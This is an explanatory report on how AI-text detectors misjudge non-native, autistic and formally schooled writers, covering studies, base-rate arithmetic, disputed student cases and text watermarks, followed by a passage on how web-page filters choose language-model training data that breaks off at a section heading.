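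Detectors' accuracy also varies with the writer's proficiency. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (Basani and Chen, 2025) used 1,426 English essays by German and Spanish speakers, graded from A1 (beginner) to C2 (near-native). Three-quarters of the essays were used to set up three detectors, and the rest to test them. Average accuracy was 82.1% for DivEye, the paper's own detector, 71.7% for Fast-DetectGPT and 68.3% for Binoculars. All three did worst on beginners' essays and improved as the writers' English improved. The study had no native group, and beginners probably wrote shorter texts, which are harder to classify. But the trend suggests that "non-native" is too broad a category, and that a result for graduate students may not apply to people in their first year of English.

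However, even researchers with good English may be wrongly flagged. The Brighter Side of News' *AI has a hidden bias against non-native English authors, study finds* reports that a study of journal abstracts in *PeerJ Computer Science* found higher "false accusation rates" for non-native authors, even when the detectors only had to separate wholly human from wholly AI-written abstracts. The measure counts an abstract as falsely accused if any of the tools flagged it, so it describes the risk to an author whose editor tries several detectors and overstates the risk from a single one.

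The clearest negative result from academics who don't sell a detector comes from a study of Czech. Al Ali and colleagues tested a simple word-count classifier, a larger trained classifier and a commercial detector, and found no systematic bias against non-native speakers. The word-count classifier wrongly flagged 8.7% of 450 essays by learners and 6.2% of 450 by native-speaking schoolchildren, a difference that chance could explain. For advanced learners and older native pupils, the rate was 24.1% in both groups, though each had only 29 essays. The finding shows that a gap is not inevitable, but it can't settle the question for English, because Czech learners make many errors in word endings, which raise perplexity.

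### The same manuscript before and after editing

The before-and-after comparison by Park and colleagues avoids the problems of comparing different groups of writers. Their full data set has 135,389 pairs of documents that the editing firm Wordvice handled between 2018 and 2025. A little over half were academic papers, and more than a third were admission essays. The median document was 950 words long, much longer than the TOEFL essays. The editors were native speakers, and company rules forbade them to use AI for rewriting.

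Here are the shares of pre-ChatGPT documents that eight of the 13 detectors wrongly flagged:

| Detector | Family | Before editing | After editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-rank | token statistics | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | classifier | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | zero-shot | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | zero-shot | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
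| BiScope | zero-shot | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | zero-shot | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The same edits made Fast-DetectGPT more likely to classify the text as AI-written and MAGE less likely to. The effects also grew with the amount of editing. MAGE's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.03 for the least edited fifth of documents and by 0.21 for the most edited fifth. Entropy-based scores rose more in documents that were edited more. However, these relationships are weak, with the amount of editing explaining at most about 4% of the variation in any detector's score changes. Only seven of the 13 detectors' scores shifted enough to pass the usual thresholds for practical importance.

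Editing towards native style did not push all the detectors' scores the same way, as it should have if detectors simply flagged low-perplexity text and learners were flagged because their English was predictable. Native-sounding edits also don't always change predictability in the same direction. The wording used in the experiment by Liang and colleagues raised perplexity, whereas the Wordvice editors' corrections probably lowered it. No single piece of advice can help learners avoid false flags from every detector, because the correction that helps with MAGE hurts with Fast-DetectGPT.

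MAGE behaved oddly in another way. It flagged 21.9% of the unedited documents from 2018 to 2022, but only 10.1% of those from 2023 to 2025, when some authors had presumably started using ChatGPT. (That 21.9% comes from a second set of results for the earlier years, which Park and colleagues don't reconcile with the 16.7% above. MAGE and Fast-DetectGPT move in the same directions in both sets. DivEye doesn't: its flag rate rises slightly after editing in one and falls in the other.)

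The range from 0% to 100% is less informative than it looks, because the 100% comes from a badly placed threshold. Park and colleagues used a separate formula to convert each detector's raw output to a score between 0 and 1, and flagged any text that scored 0.5 or more. Under their formula for Log-rank, a text avoids being flagged only if its average log-rank is above 5.5. The writer's typical word would have to be about 245th on the model's list of likely next words, and hardly any fluent English is that unpredictable. The 100% therefore gives almost no indication of how Log-rank would treat learners at a sensible threshold.

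The 0.0% for Binoculars is doubtful for a different reason. The formula Park and colleagues published gives higher ratios a higher AI score and flags only ratios above 1.0, whereas Binoculars was designed to flag ratios below about 0.9. If both papers mean the same ratio, Park and colleagues used the detector backwards. Their average score of 0.384 corresponds to a ratio of about 0.905, very close to the original cutoff, so Binoculars as designed might have flagged a large share of these documents.

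Park and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute rates depend on the thresholds, and the direction of the score changes is much better evidence. Even so, without a native-speaking control group the study can't show bias against non-native writers. It has no edited AI text for comparison, and it doesn't cover any commercial detector. Wordvice, where one of the three authors works, also has an interest in how detectors treat edited manuscripts. (The finding that editing can raise an AI score is hardly an advertisement for editing.)

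### Training data, thresholds and length

The companies that report low error rates for learners say they trained their detectors on learners' writing. Turnitin included writing by second-language learners and by English users from non-English-speaking countries. Pangram also retrained its classifier on human texts that it had wrongly flagged as AI-generated. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes the procedure. Pangram runs a first version of the classifier on about 28 million human documents and collects the false positives. A language model then writes a "mirror" of each, similar in content, and both versions go into the training data for the next round.

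To handle learners' English, Emi says, Pangram also uses informal text from social media and reviews, English pages from foreign web domains, and AI essays that it requests "in the style of a nonnative English speaker". Including those AI essays stops the classifier from learning to treat plain English as a sign of either a human or a machine. The approach is sensible, but nobody outside the company can tell which part of it reduces errors, and Emi says that Pangram can't be exactly sure either. A convincing test would be to train the same detector with and without learners' essays and compare the errors.

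A detector's threshold can matter as much as its training. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (Ozaman, 2026) studied Kazakh, which the major commercial detectors don't list as supported. Ozaman is a researcher at Nazarbayev University who has released a free detector. Five popular detectors trained on English did badly on 3,811 human passages that predate ChatGPT, and one flagged 81.4% of them as AI-written. Kazakh is further from these detectors' training data than learners' English is, but the remedies are still informative.

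Ozaman trained a classifier on Kazakh that ranked machine text above human text almost perfectly, but at its default threshold it flagged 76 of every 1,000 human passages. A threshold set on 391 human passages the classifier had not seen cut this to 8 per 1,000. At that threshold, it caught nearly 99% of machine text from the four language models represented in its training data, but only 47% from one Kazakh-built model and 63% from another. Adjusting the threshold didn't help the five English-trained detectors because they could barely distinguish machine text from human text. When set to flag about 1% of human Kazakh text, none caught more than 1.3% of the machine text.

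A university could do the same with a few hundred essays that its own students wrote before 2022. The sample would need to be fairly large, because with 391 passages an intended rate of 1% can end up anywhere from 0.4% to 2.6%. It would also need to include enough learners. Janga and Zhan (*How Short Is Too Short?*, 2026) set a single threshold to flag 5% of human text from three sources combined. For one detector, at a length of 50 tokens, the actual rate was 13.2% for Wikipedia and 0.8% for news. A threshold set on a mixture of native and non-native essays could hide a similar imbalance. Janga and Zhan didn't test learners' writing, but they recommend calibrating and testing separately for groups such as non-native writers.

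To use separate thresholds, the school would have to know each student's first language. If learners' essays score higher, a more lenient threshold for them would also let more of their AI-written essays through, which some teachers would call unfair to native speakers.

Length is the third factor. Because averages over fewer tokens are noisier, human scores spread out as texts get shorter, and the effect on false positives is easy to calculate. Suppose a threshold flags 1% of human texts at 200 tokens. On a bell curve, it then lies 2.33 standard deviations above the human average. At 50 tokens the standard deviation is twice as large, so the same threshold is only 1.16 standard deviations above the average, and 12.2% of human texts exceed it. Janga and Zhan give the general formula:

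false positive rate at n tokens = 1 − Φ(2.33 × √(n / 200))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations.

| Tokens | Human texts flagged |
| --- | --- |
| 200 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 5.0% |
| 50 | 12.2% |
| 10 | 30.1% |

The formula assumes that the average human score doesn't change with length, which was true of Binoculars. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of human texts at 200 tokens, it flagged 16.7% at 50 tokens and 29.4% at 10. But the false positive rate of a detector based on average log probability fell to 1.0% at 10 tokens, because short passages give the model little context and so look less predictable and more human. Setting a separate threshold for each length brought both detectors' false positive rates to about 5%, but Binoculars then caught only 59% of machine texts at 200 tokens and 11% at 10. Janga and Zhan conclude that a detector should sometimes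 give no verdict, which is in effect what Turnitin does below 300 words.

Trained classifiers can also be biased against short texts. Ozaman's classifier flagged 24.4% of human passages cut to 50 words, compared with 7.6% at full length. The machine texts in its training data were shorter on average than the human ones, so it had learned to associate short length with machine writing. When Ozaman added texts from two language models that write even shorter texts, the false positive rate for 50-word passages rose to 82.2%. Training on texts of matched lengths and using separate thresholds for short passages reduced that rate to 1.3%, but the detector then missed about a third of 50-word machine excerpts. If learners write less than native speakers in the same exam time, a detector with this bias would flag them more often even if their vocabulary and grammar had no effect on the result.

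*Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) is more pessimistic about such repairs. It argues that trained classifiers, much like zero-shot detectors, mostly measure how typical a text is, and that developers can't remove the bias because the detector relies on the property that causes it. If so, making a detector fairer to people who write typical prose must also make it somewhat worse at detecting AI. The argument is plausible for detectors that measure little else, but how much worse they would get depends on how much learners' English and machine text overlap. Pangram's figures, if accurate, suggest that a good classifier can separate the two with few errors. MAGE's results also fit the theory poorly, since editing presumably made the manuscripts more typical and yet lowered their scores.

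### Autistic writers and formal English

Like English learners, some autistic writers say that detectors mistake their style for a machine's. Diagnostic manuals describe autistic language as formal, repetitive or pedantic. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, by Chambers and Kelley of George Mason University, tested the claim on 59,947 Reddit posts, comparing posts from 13 forums for autistic people with posts from 12 general forums with a similar personal style. OpenAI's GPT-2 detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others.

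Shorter posts were more likely to be flagged, and posts in the autism forums were shorter. To remove this difference, Chambers and Kelley dropped the shortest posts and cut the rest to exactly 300 words. The detector then flagged 1.7% of posts from the autism forums and 1.2% of the comparison posts, a difference of about five false flags per 1,000 posts. After they controlled for other features of the text, the odds of a flag were about 50% higher for the autism forums. Perplexity doesn't explain the gap, because posts from the autism forums had slightly higher perplexity on average. The data don't show who was autistic, and some of the posts date from after ChatGPT's release. The detector is also from 2019, so the study is weak evidence about the detectors that schools use now.

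OpenAI's detector flagged under 2% of these Reddit posts, while the RoBERTa classifier that Park and colleagues tested, a version of the same detector, flagged 93% of their manuscripts. The type of writing evidently affected the flag rate far more than which of the two groups a Reddit user belonged to. Doughman, Afzal and colleagues likewise found in *Exploring the Limitations of Detecting Machine-Generated Text* that classifiers are highly sensitive to a text's style and complexity. A group whose members have to write in a style that detectors often flag will be flagged more often, even if the detector treats everyone who writes that way alike.

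Some Kenyan and Nigerian writers argue that schools in their countries teach a formal English with elevated vocabulary, explicit connectives such as *moreover* and carefully balanced paragraphs, and that examiners reward it. Chatbots write in much the same way. These writers say people come under suspicion because they learned the school's English well, whereas the usual explanation for the TOEFL results is that the test-takers' English was limited.

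None of the tests above reports separate results for Kenyan or Nigerian writers, so the evidence about them is indirect. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* points out that researchers look for unfairness between kinds of writers and tend to overlook the conditions of writing, such as a formal register or a rigid template, which anyone can use. The Czech results fit this point about formal writing, since the word-count classifier did far worse on thesis abstracts, a very formal genre, than on essays. *Who Writes What* (2025) notes that detectors trained on too narrow a range of the world's Englishes could be biased.

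Other results go against the argument. MAGE was less likely to judge a manuscript AI-written after editors had polished it. Three of the four detectors that Basu and colleagues tested did worse on sentences in Gen Z slang than on the same sentences in standard English, so informality can be a risk too, at least in very short texts. The argument is probably right about some detectors and wrong about others. It may describe human readers, who have their own ideas about what a chatbot sounds like, better than it describes software. To find out, researchers would need essays, ideally old exam scripts, that Kenyan, Nigerian, British and American students of the same age wrote on the same questions before ChatGPT came out.

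## What happens to writers who are wrongly flagged?

A teacher should weigh a flag by how likely it is to be right, which can differ a great deal between two students with the same score. Suppose 1,000 students, 300 of them non-native writers, each hand in an essay. A language model wrote 10% of the essays in each group, and the detector flags 90% of those. Its false positive rate is 1% for native writers and 10% for non-native writers.

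| | Native writers | Non-native writers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-written essays | 70 | 30 |
| AI-written and flagged | 63 | 27 |
| Human-written essays | 630 | 270 |
| Human-written but flagged | about 6 | 27 |
| Share of flags that are right | 91% | 50% |

Flags are right about nine times in ten on native writers' essays, but only about half the time on non-native writers' essays. Non-native writers make up 30% of the class and receive about 81% of the false flags. If the false positive rate were 1% for both groups, the detector would wrongly flag only about 3 of the 270 honest essays by non-native writers, and 91% of the flags in each group would be right.

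The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

odds that a flag is right = odds that an essay is AI-written × (catch rate / false positive rate)

With 10% of essays AI-written, the starting odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 90/10 gives even odds, and multiplying by 90/1 gives 10 to 1. (The 10% false positive rate is only an illustration, since measured rates for learners vary widely between detectors.)

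At a 1% false positive rate, an honest student who writes 40 essays has a one-in-three chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a student's style carries over from one essay to the next. False flags would then fall repeatedly on fewer students, and a teacher could easily mistake the second flag for confirmation of the first. Agreement between several detectors on one essay can mislead in the same way. All seven detectors that Liang and colleagues tested flagged the same 18 human-written TOEFL essays as AI-generated.

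Nobody knows the true share of AI-written essays. For *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, a report for the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank, Stephenson and Armstrong (2026) polled 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates in December 2025. Of these, 94% had used generative AI to help with assessed work, most commonly to explain concepts. A quarter had generated text and edited it before putting it in their work, and 12% had put AI text in directly, up from 3% in 2024. These are shares of students who have ever done so, not shares of essays. Many students also use AI on their own prose. In the survey, 37% had used it to edit their writing that academic year, and 31% for translation or language support. A detector can therefore be right that a student used AI on an essay when the student has broken no rule.

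### Decisions by universities and OpenAI

In August 2023, Vanderbilt University announced that it was disabling Turnitin's AI detector. Its *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) starts from the 1% false positive rate that Turnitin claimed at launch. The university had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, so at that rate the detector could have wrongly flagged around 750 of them.

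The 750 false flags are a projection from Turnitin's own figure, not a count. Vanderbilt also complained that Turnitin had enabled the detector with less than a day's notice and at first no way to disable it, and had not explained which patterns it looked for. The university cited evidence of bias against non-native writers as well, but that evidence came from the study by Liang and colleagues, which did not test Turnitin. In a later Bloomberg Businessweek investigation, *AI Detectors Falsely Accuse Students of Cheating* (Davalos and Yin, 2024), Turnitin's vice president for AI, Eric Wang, said that internal tests showed no false accusations of students with English as a second language. Wang put the error rate for whole documents below 1%. Turnitin has given a rate of 4% for single sentences, so a teacher who builds a case on one highlighted sentence has weaker evidence than the whole-document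 rate suggests.

Other universities keep the software but limit what a score can prove. Austin Peay State University in Tennessee directs its teachers to Turnitin, but its *Generative AI Resources* warns them not to treat detector results as conclusive and says any review should include a direct conversation with the student. The University of Kansas' *Why you should use caution with AI detectors* describes the tool's output as "information, not an indictment". ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet* quotes a firmer rule that instructors must have evidence beyond the score to meet the "preponderance of evidence" standard, meaning more likely than not.

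That rule is stricter than the arithmetic requires when a detector is good. At a 1% false positive rate, the flags in the example above are 91% likely to be right, well above the "more likely than not" standard. But one in eleven flagged students would still be innocent, and a university that punished on the score alone could not tell which ones. At a 10% rate, the score doesn't meet the standard. Do (2026), the founder of an education technology company, therefore argues in a post for HEPI, *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, that universities should publish the false positive rate they assume and interpret it using their own number of submissions and share of international students. Few universities could do this well now, because they would need a rate measured on their own students.

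Schools may not always follow their written rules. Keith Altman, a lawyer whose firm represents accused students, told the ABA Journal that some students are penalized based solely on a detector's output. Altman has an obvious interest in saying so, and the article gives no count of such cases.

In 2024 OpenAI was withholding a different kind of detector, based on a text watermark. The watermark slightly shifts a model's word choices in a pattern that matching software can later look for. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) describes the method as highly accurate but "trivial" for a determined cheat to get around, for instance by having another model reword the text. Even a low false positive rate would produce many errors across a large volume of text. The company also worried that watermarking could stigmatise AI as a writing aid for non-native speakers.

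This last worry has little to do with the TOEFL results. A watermark should avoid most of the bias that comes from judging style, because a learner who writes plain English has no particular reason to match its hidden pattern. The learners at risk would be those who wrote their own essays and asked ChatGPT to fix the English. The detector would be correct that the text carried a watermark, but a teacher might wrongly conclude that ChatGPT wrote the essay. When Anthropic announced a watermark in 2026, Claude users similarly feared that readers might assume the AI had done all the work, according to Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency*.

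OpenAI had been hesitant, but European rules that took effect on 2 August 2026 now require AI companies to make generated text detectable unless it is very short, as Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text* explains. In October OpenAI announced a watermark for eligible ChatGPT text in the EU. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that with a target false positive rate of 1%, the company's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. Changing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17%.

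Anyone can check whether an image came from OpenAI's tools, but the company limits its text detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. Wider access would do little to help a wrongly accused student, because text without a watermark could still have been written with AI.

### Students who contested an accusation

A flag is certain to be a false positive only when evidence besides the writer's word, usually a date, shows who wrote the text. Davalos and Yin ran two leading detectors, GPTZero and Copyleaks, on 500 application essays that students had sent to Texas A&M University in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT. The detectors wrongly flagged 1% to 2% of them, in some cases with nearly 100% certainty. These errors harmed nobody, because the test took place long after the university had received the essays. Students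 accused since 2023 can't use a date as evidence, and almost all of their cases remain disputed.

The best-known case involving a non-native speaker is Thierry Rignol's. He is a French entrepreneur who was on Yale's executive MBA programme. According to the federal court ruling quoted in Libertarian Guide's *No Preliminary Injunction for Yale MBA Student Suing Over Discipline*, a teaching assistant flagged one of his exams in spring 2024, and the business school investigated. It had the exam checked with GPTZero. Rignol said the long, well-formatted answers were his own and cited "GPTZero's known bias against non-native English speakers", according to eDiscovery Today's *Yale AI-Cheating Dispute* (2026). Yale said it had asked twice for the Word file behind the PDF he submitted.

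The school concluded that Rignol had used AI and had not been forthcoming, and suspended him for a year. GovTech reported that he sued in February 2025, alleging discrimination against him as a non-native speaker and an attempt to coerce a false confession. The judge refused to let him sue anonymously, and in May 2025 refused to order his immediate reinstatement, according to Law360's *Rignol v. Yale University et al*. *Yale Wins Discovery Pause In Student's AI Cheating Suit* (Steele, 2025) reports that she paused the exchange of evidence that November while she considered Yale's request to dismiss the case. The suit was still unresolved in August 2026, and no court has decided whether Rignol used AI. Even if he won, the case would be a poor test of the detector, because a person's suspicion started the investigation and his candour became part of the charge.

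The University of Minnesota expelled Haishan Yang, a Chinese doctoral student, in 2025 over a preliminary exam, relying on GPTZero and the judgement of faculty members. GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026), a commercial site's summary of such cases, reports that a federal court dismissed one suit in October 2025, leaving Yang free to file again, and that the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion in February 2026. GradPilot calls the case the clearest example of a court backing a school that followed its own process. A ruling on those grounds settles whether the university acted lawfully, but it is weaker evidence about who wrote the exam.

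Most accusations never reach a court. Ken Sahib, a multilingual student who spent most of his childhood in Italy, received a zero for a reading summary at Berkeley College in New York. His professor wrote to him that "every tool I tried" had given the same result, but nobody seems to have established who wrote the summary. Sahib told Davalos and Yin that he eventually passed the course, but that he and the professor barely spoke afterwards.

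Of these three non-native speakers, one has a pending suit, one lost, and one passed the course without a formal finding either way. None has been proved to be a victim of a biased detector. The student with the clearest win is Orion Newby, a freshman at Adelphi University in New York State, whose case was not about language. He sued after the university found that he had used AI on a history essay. In January 2026 a judge called the finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered Adelphi to expunge his record, according to Rutgers Bloustein School's *Samuel Quoted in AI Lawsuit Against Student* (2026).

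Two other cases in the Bloomberg investigation show that the outcome can depend heavily on the institution. Moira Olmsted, who was studying to be a teacher at Central Methodist University, got a zero after a detector flagged a reading summary. She explained that she is autistic and writes in a formulaic way. The university changed the grade but warned her that it would treat another flag like plagiarism, even though her ordinary style may have caused the first one. Marley Stevens, at the University of North Georgia, said she had used only Grammarly's standard spelling and grammar checks. A disciplinary hearing found that she had cheated, and she spent a year on academic probation.

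These cases can't show how often non-native writers face false accusations. Students who sue or speak to reporters are unusual, and a student on a visa, or one who can't afford a lawyer, may prefer to accept a zero.

### Editors and publishers

Mistakes in publishing are even harder to detect, because an editor can reject a manuscript without giving a reason. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, learned that several detectors had flagged her writing sample only because a prospective client emailed to tell her. McGraw told Johnston that she had written it all herself, and she believes the flags are why she didn't get the job of writing a full book proposal. The client confirmed the screening but said the decision was based on experience and fit.

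A better-established false positive comes from the science writer Janelle Shane. In late 2022 she tested passages from a book she had published in 2019, and one detector classified a passage as machine-written with 98.7% confidence. Johnston suggests that the book may have been in a language model's training data, a problem that an unpublished manuscript wouldn't have.

Editors turn to detectors because they receive so many submissions. *Clarkesworld*, a science-fiction magazine, received about 1,100 a month in 2021 and twice that by February 2023, when it had to stop accepting them temporarily. Its editor, Neil Clarke, doesn't use detectors to screen manuscripts, but thinks some could help if editors check the findings. "Submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation," Clarke told Johnston.

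A quiet rejection protects the author's reputation, which matters because authors can lose contracts over false positives, as the Authors Guild warned in May 2026. But it also prevents the author from contesting the error. If a magazine's detector flagged Nigerian or Korean authors too often, neither the authors nor the editor would be likely to notice.

Recent accuracy tests don't remove the concern. Johnston describes a June 2026 comparison of four detectors in which Pangram identified 37 of 40 papers that mixed human and AI text, and 37 of 40 in which a person had rewritten AI material. Neither figure measures how often Pangram wrongly flags papers written entirely by people.

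### How writers adapt

Many of the people affected by detectors have never been accused. In the survey by Stephenson and Armstrong, 42% of students said the risk of being accused of cheating made them less likely to use AI. That was the most common deterrent, though down from 53% a year earlier. The question covers fair accusations as well as false ones, so it doesn't measure fear of detectors. Some students described that fear in written comments, including one who didn't use AI at all but felt "the anxiety of avoiding certain words in essays". The published results don't separate students by first language.

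Some writers collect evidence that they wrote their own work. After her warning, Olmsted recorded her screen while she worked and wrote in Google Docs, which keeps a history of every change. Companies now sell tools for collecting this kind of evidence. Grammarly built one that records whether a student typed a passage, pasted it or had AI generate it, and Turnitin was developing a service to show how a student put an assignment together.

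A history of drafts is better evidence than a style score, but it isn't conclusive. A cheat can type out a chatbot's answer by hand, while an honest learner who drafts in Spanish, translates the text and pastes in the result leaves a history that looks suspicious. Students also need to know in advance to keep these records, and newcomers to a country's universities are probably the least likely to know.

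Other writers change their prose. Nathan Mendoza, a chemical engineering student in San Diego, runs his assignments through GPTZero before handing them in. He told Davalos and Yin that he spends most of his time on an assignment rewording it to avoid a false flag, and he thinks the changes make it worse. McGraw has given up em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas on purpose. Rewording is harder for someone with a limited vocabulary, who may know only one way to phrase a sentence. Fear of being flagged could lead such a writer to start using AI, either a chatbot or a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to get past detectors. Liang and colleagues' experiment with rewritten essays suggests that this could keep the writer from being flagged.

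Some students give up grammar tools. Kaitlyn Abellar, a student at a Florida college, uninstalled Grammarly and similar plug-ins. When Davalos and Yin tested the software, its spelling and grammar suggestions had only a marginal effect on detectors' scores, but asking it to "improve" an essay or make it sound academic could change the result from 100% human to 100% AI. Giving up the spell checker therefore does little to lower a student's risk of being flagged, and it hurts English learners more than native speakers because learners make more of the mistakes a spell checker corrects.

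### The case for using detectors

Honest non-native students can also lose out if nobody checks for AI text, because they may compete for grades with classmates who submit a chatbot's fluent English. About 42% of the students in the HEPI survey thought AI-generated content would get a good grade in their subject. Several resented this, and one complained that users were "scoring higher for not even doing their own work". Where teachers reward fluency, learners who follow the rules would be at the greatest disadvantage.

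Teachers can still suspect students of using AI when a detector is switched off. Without help, the students in Gehrmann and colleagues' trial could tell human from machine text only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. The trial used text generators from 2019, and current models write much better. Adam Lloyd, an English professor at the University of Maryland, prefers to rely on knowing how each student writes, and talks to students before accusing anyone. This approach is humane but works best in small classes. Vanderbilt advises comparing a suspicious essay with the student's earlier work, but this can mislead teachers when an English learner improves quickly over a term. A teacher might also find polished prose more suspicious from someone with a foreign accent, whereas a detector analyzes only the text, and researchers can measure its errors.

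The alternatives to detection also have drawbacks. Writing essays in class removes most of the doubt about authorship but puts people who write slowly in English under time pressure. An oral discussion of an essay tests how well students speak as well as whether they understand their own argument.

Detectors are therefore easiest to justify when they have a very low false positive rate on learners' writing and are used to decide which essays deserve a closer look. Even a mediocre detector becomes more useful with a second, independent check. In the opening example, the detector flagged 27 honest and 27 AI-written essays by non-native writers. Suppose that 24 of the honest students can produce convincing drafts and talk through their argument, and that 3 of the students who used AI can pass the same check dishonestly. The teacher would then pursue cases against 27 students, of whom 24 (89%)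 had used AI and 3 were honest.

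## How does a filter decide which web pages a model is trained on?

Students usually find out when a detector has flagged them, but website owners never learn that a filter dropped one of their pages. The model's developer seldom knows either, because there are far too many pages for people to check. Reflection AI began with 245 billion raw web pages when it built its first open model (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026), and software made almost all the decisions about which to keep.

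A page normally has to pass a series of filters, any one of which can remove it. An invented example is a 400-word newsletter from a village in the Philippines, with 240 words in English and 160 in Tagalog. It announces a basketball league, thanks donors by name and lists events at the village hall.

### Finding the text and labelling its language

A crawler downloads the newsletter as code, mixed with menus, cookie notices and formatting, so an extraction program has to find the text. *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper behind the DCLM corpus, found that two strict extractors worked better than the ready-made text files that Common Crawl supplies. Reflection wrote its own extractor because others often corrupt or drop mathematics and code. For its Gopher model, DeepMind looked for blocks of text at the same level of a page's structure, a pattern its developers had noticed on high-quality pages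 (*Scaling Language Models*, 2021). A newsletter that a volunteer laid out unusually could lose text at this stage, before any filter scores it.

Many pipelines also remove duplicate text early. *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) found that repeated paragraphs made up 70% of the text in a Common Crawl snapshot. Much of this was English boilerplate, such as cookie warnings, on pages in other languages. Removing it before identifying each page's language kept many pages in smaller languages that the software would otherwise have labelled as English or discarded. The effect on bilingual pages is less predictable, since removing an English menu from a page in English and Tagalog makes the page look more Tagalog to the software.

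The language identifier in CCNet is a fastText classifier, a small, fast type of model, trained mostly on Wikipedia and collections of translated text. It uses the short strings of letters in a page to give each of 176 languages a score between 0 and 1. CCNet assigns the page to the highest-scoring language if its score is above 0.5, and otherwise discards the page.

Suppose the newsletter scores 0.58 for English. It enters CCNet's English collection but fails the stricter cutoffs of RefinedWeb (0.65) and C4 (0.99). If the editor then adds a few more lines of Tagalog and the scores become 0.48 for English and 0.45 for Tagalog, CCNet puts the page in neither collection, although it contains good text in both languages. The loss matters more for Tagalog because it has far fewer pages. From one snapshot, Wenzek and colleagues got 707 million English pages and only 192,000 Tagalog ones.

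### Blocklists and simple rules

Developers use blocklists to remove pornography and other unwanted material. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a filter that checks only a page's address, blocking 4.6 million domains and scoring the words in each address by severity. *MAP-Neo* (2024), which documents an open model for English and Chinese, describes a blocklist that is applied to the text itself and removes pages containing words related to pornography, politics or violence.

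Word lists can't account for context. A list that includes political terms might remove the village newsletter for reporting a local election, and one that includes Spanish swear words might remove it for advertising *puto*, a steamed rice cake whose name is an obscenity in Spanish. Gopher's developers used Google's SafeSearch instead, because earlier research had found that word lists disproportionately remove inoffensive text associated with minority groups.

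The next filters are simple rules about the form of the text. The best-known set comes from *Scaling Language Models*, and later developers have copied it widely. A page stays only if it meets all of these conditions:

| Property | Gopher's rule | The newsletter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 50 to 100,000 words | 400 |
| Average word length | 3 to 10 characters | 5 |
| Hash signs or ellipses per word | at most 0.1 of either | 0.01 |
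| Lines that start with a bullet | at most 90% | 30% |
| Lines that end in an ellipsis | at most 30% | 10% |
| Words with at least one letter | at least 80% | 85% |
| Common English words | at least 2 | 75 |

The last rule counts the stop words *the*, *be*, *to*, *of*, *and*, *that*, *have* and *with*. The newsletter passes every test, though it could fail the one on letters if it had more basketball scores and phone numbers. A front page of teasers ending in "…" would fail the ellipsis test.

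A second group of Gopher's rules removes repetitive pages. For example, the filter removes a page if more than 30% of its lines are duplicates, or if its most frequent two-word phrase accounts for more than 20% of its characters. If the newsletter has 40 lines and its events calendar repeats "Venue: Village Hall" under each event, 13 duplicate lines are enough for the filter to remove it.

Some later versions are more likely to reject mixed-language pages. *FLUX* (2026) keeps Gopher's thresholds but adds a rule that at least 20% of a page's words must be stop words. If 75 of the newsletter's English words and none of its Tagalog words count as stop words, they make up 31% of the English part but 19% of the whole page, so the page fails. *MAP-Neo* requires only 6%.

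Gopher's developers chose these rules partly because they look neutral, but the rules can remove a lot of good text. Reflection tested the standard Gopher rules on the mathematics, science and programming pages it had selected from the web for its final training data. The rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the text in each category, about 1.8 trillion tokens in all. Reflection avoided this loss by separating technical pages first and giving them their own filters. It ran this test because it was building a model for coding and reasoning. Its account of the English web filters mentions no similar test on dialect or regional English.

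Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied common filters to a random sample of Common Crawl and measured the share of the text that was left:

| Filter | Text left |
| --- | --- |
| Stop-word rule alone | 50.4% |
| Repetition rules alone | 45.3% |
| English identification alone | 28.2% |
| A set of filters modelled on RefinedWeb's, including those above | 13% |
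| The same set, plus deduplication and DCLM's quality classifier | 2.1% |

At least 22% of the text passed the stop-word rule but not the English filter, so the stop-word rule is a very weak test of English. Earlier steps remove most of the text, and deduplication and the quality classifier then remove five-sixths of what is left.

### Perplexity under a Wikipedia model

CCNet uses the first kind of quality score, in which low perplexity under a language model trained on Wikipedia counts as high quality. Wenzek and colleagues trained a 5-gram model for each of 48 languages. A 5-gram model predicts each token from only the four before it, so it is fast enough to run on billions of pages.

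They then sorted the pages in each language by perplexity and split them into equal thirds, called head, middle and tail. Because the cutoffs are relative, a third of the pages in a language end up in the tail even if all of them are well written.

Wenzek and colleagues found perplexity a "relative good proxy for quality". News and other well-written text was mostly in the head, while lists of keywords had high perplexities. But the tail also contained valid text whose vocabulary was very different from Wikipedia's, including blog comments written like speech and forums full of specialist jargon. So they removed nothing based on the score and left that choice to the data's users. Many later developers did remove pages. Lucy and colleagues list cutoffs that keep either the best-scoring third or the best-scoring two-thirds.

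Low perplexity doesn't guarantee good text either. *Scaling Language Models* points out that a language model can give repetitive text a high probability. The paper cites this as one reason for not ranking pages by perplexity, along with concerns about cost and unintended bias.

### Classifiers trained on a reference corpus

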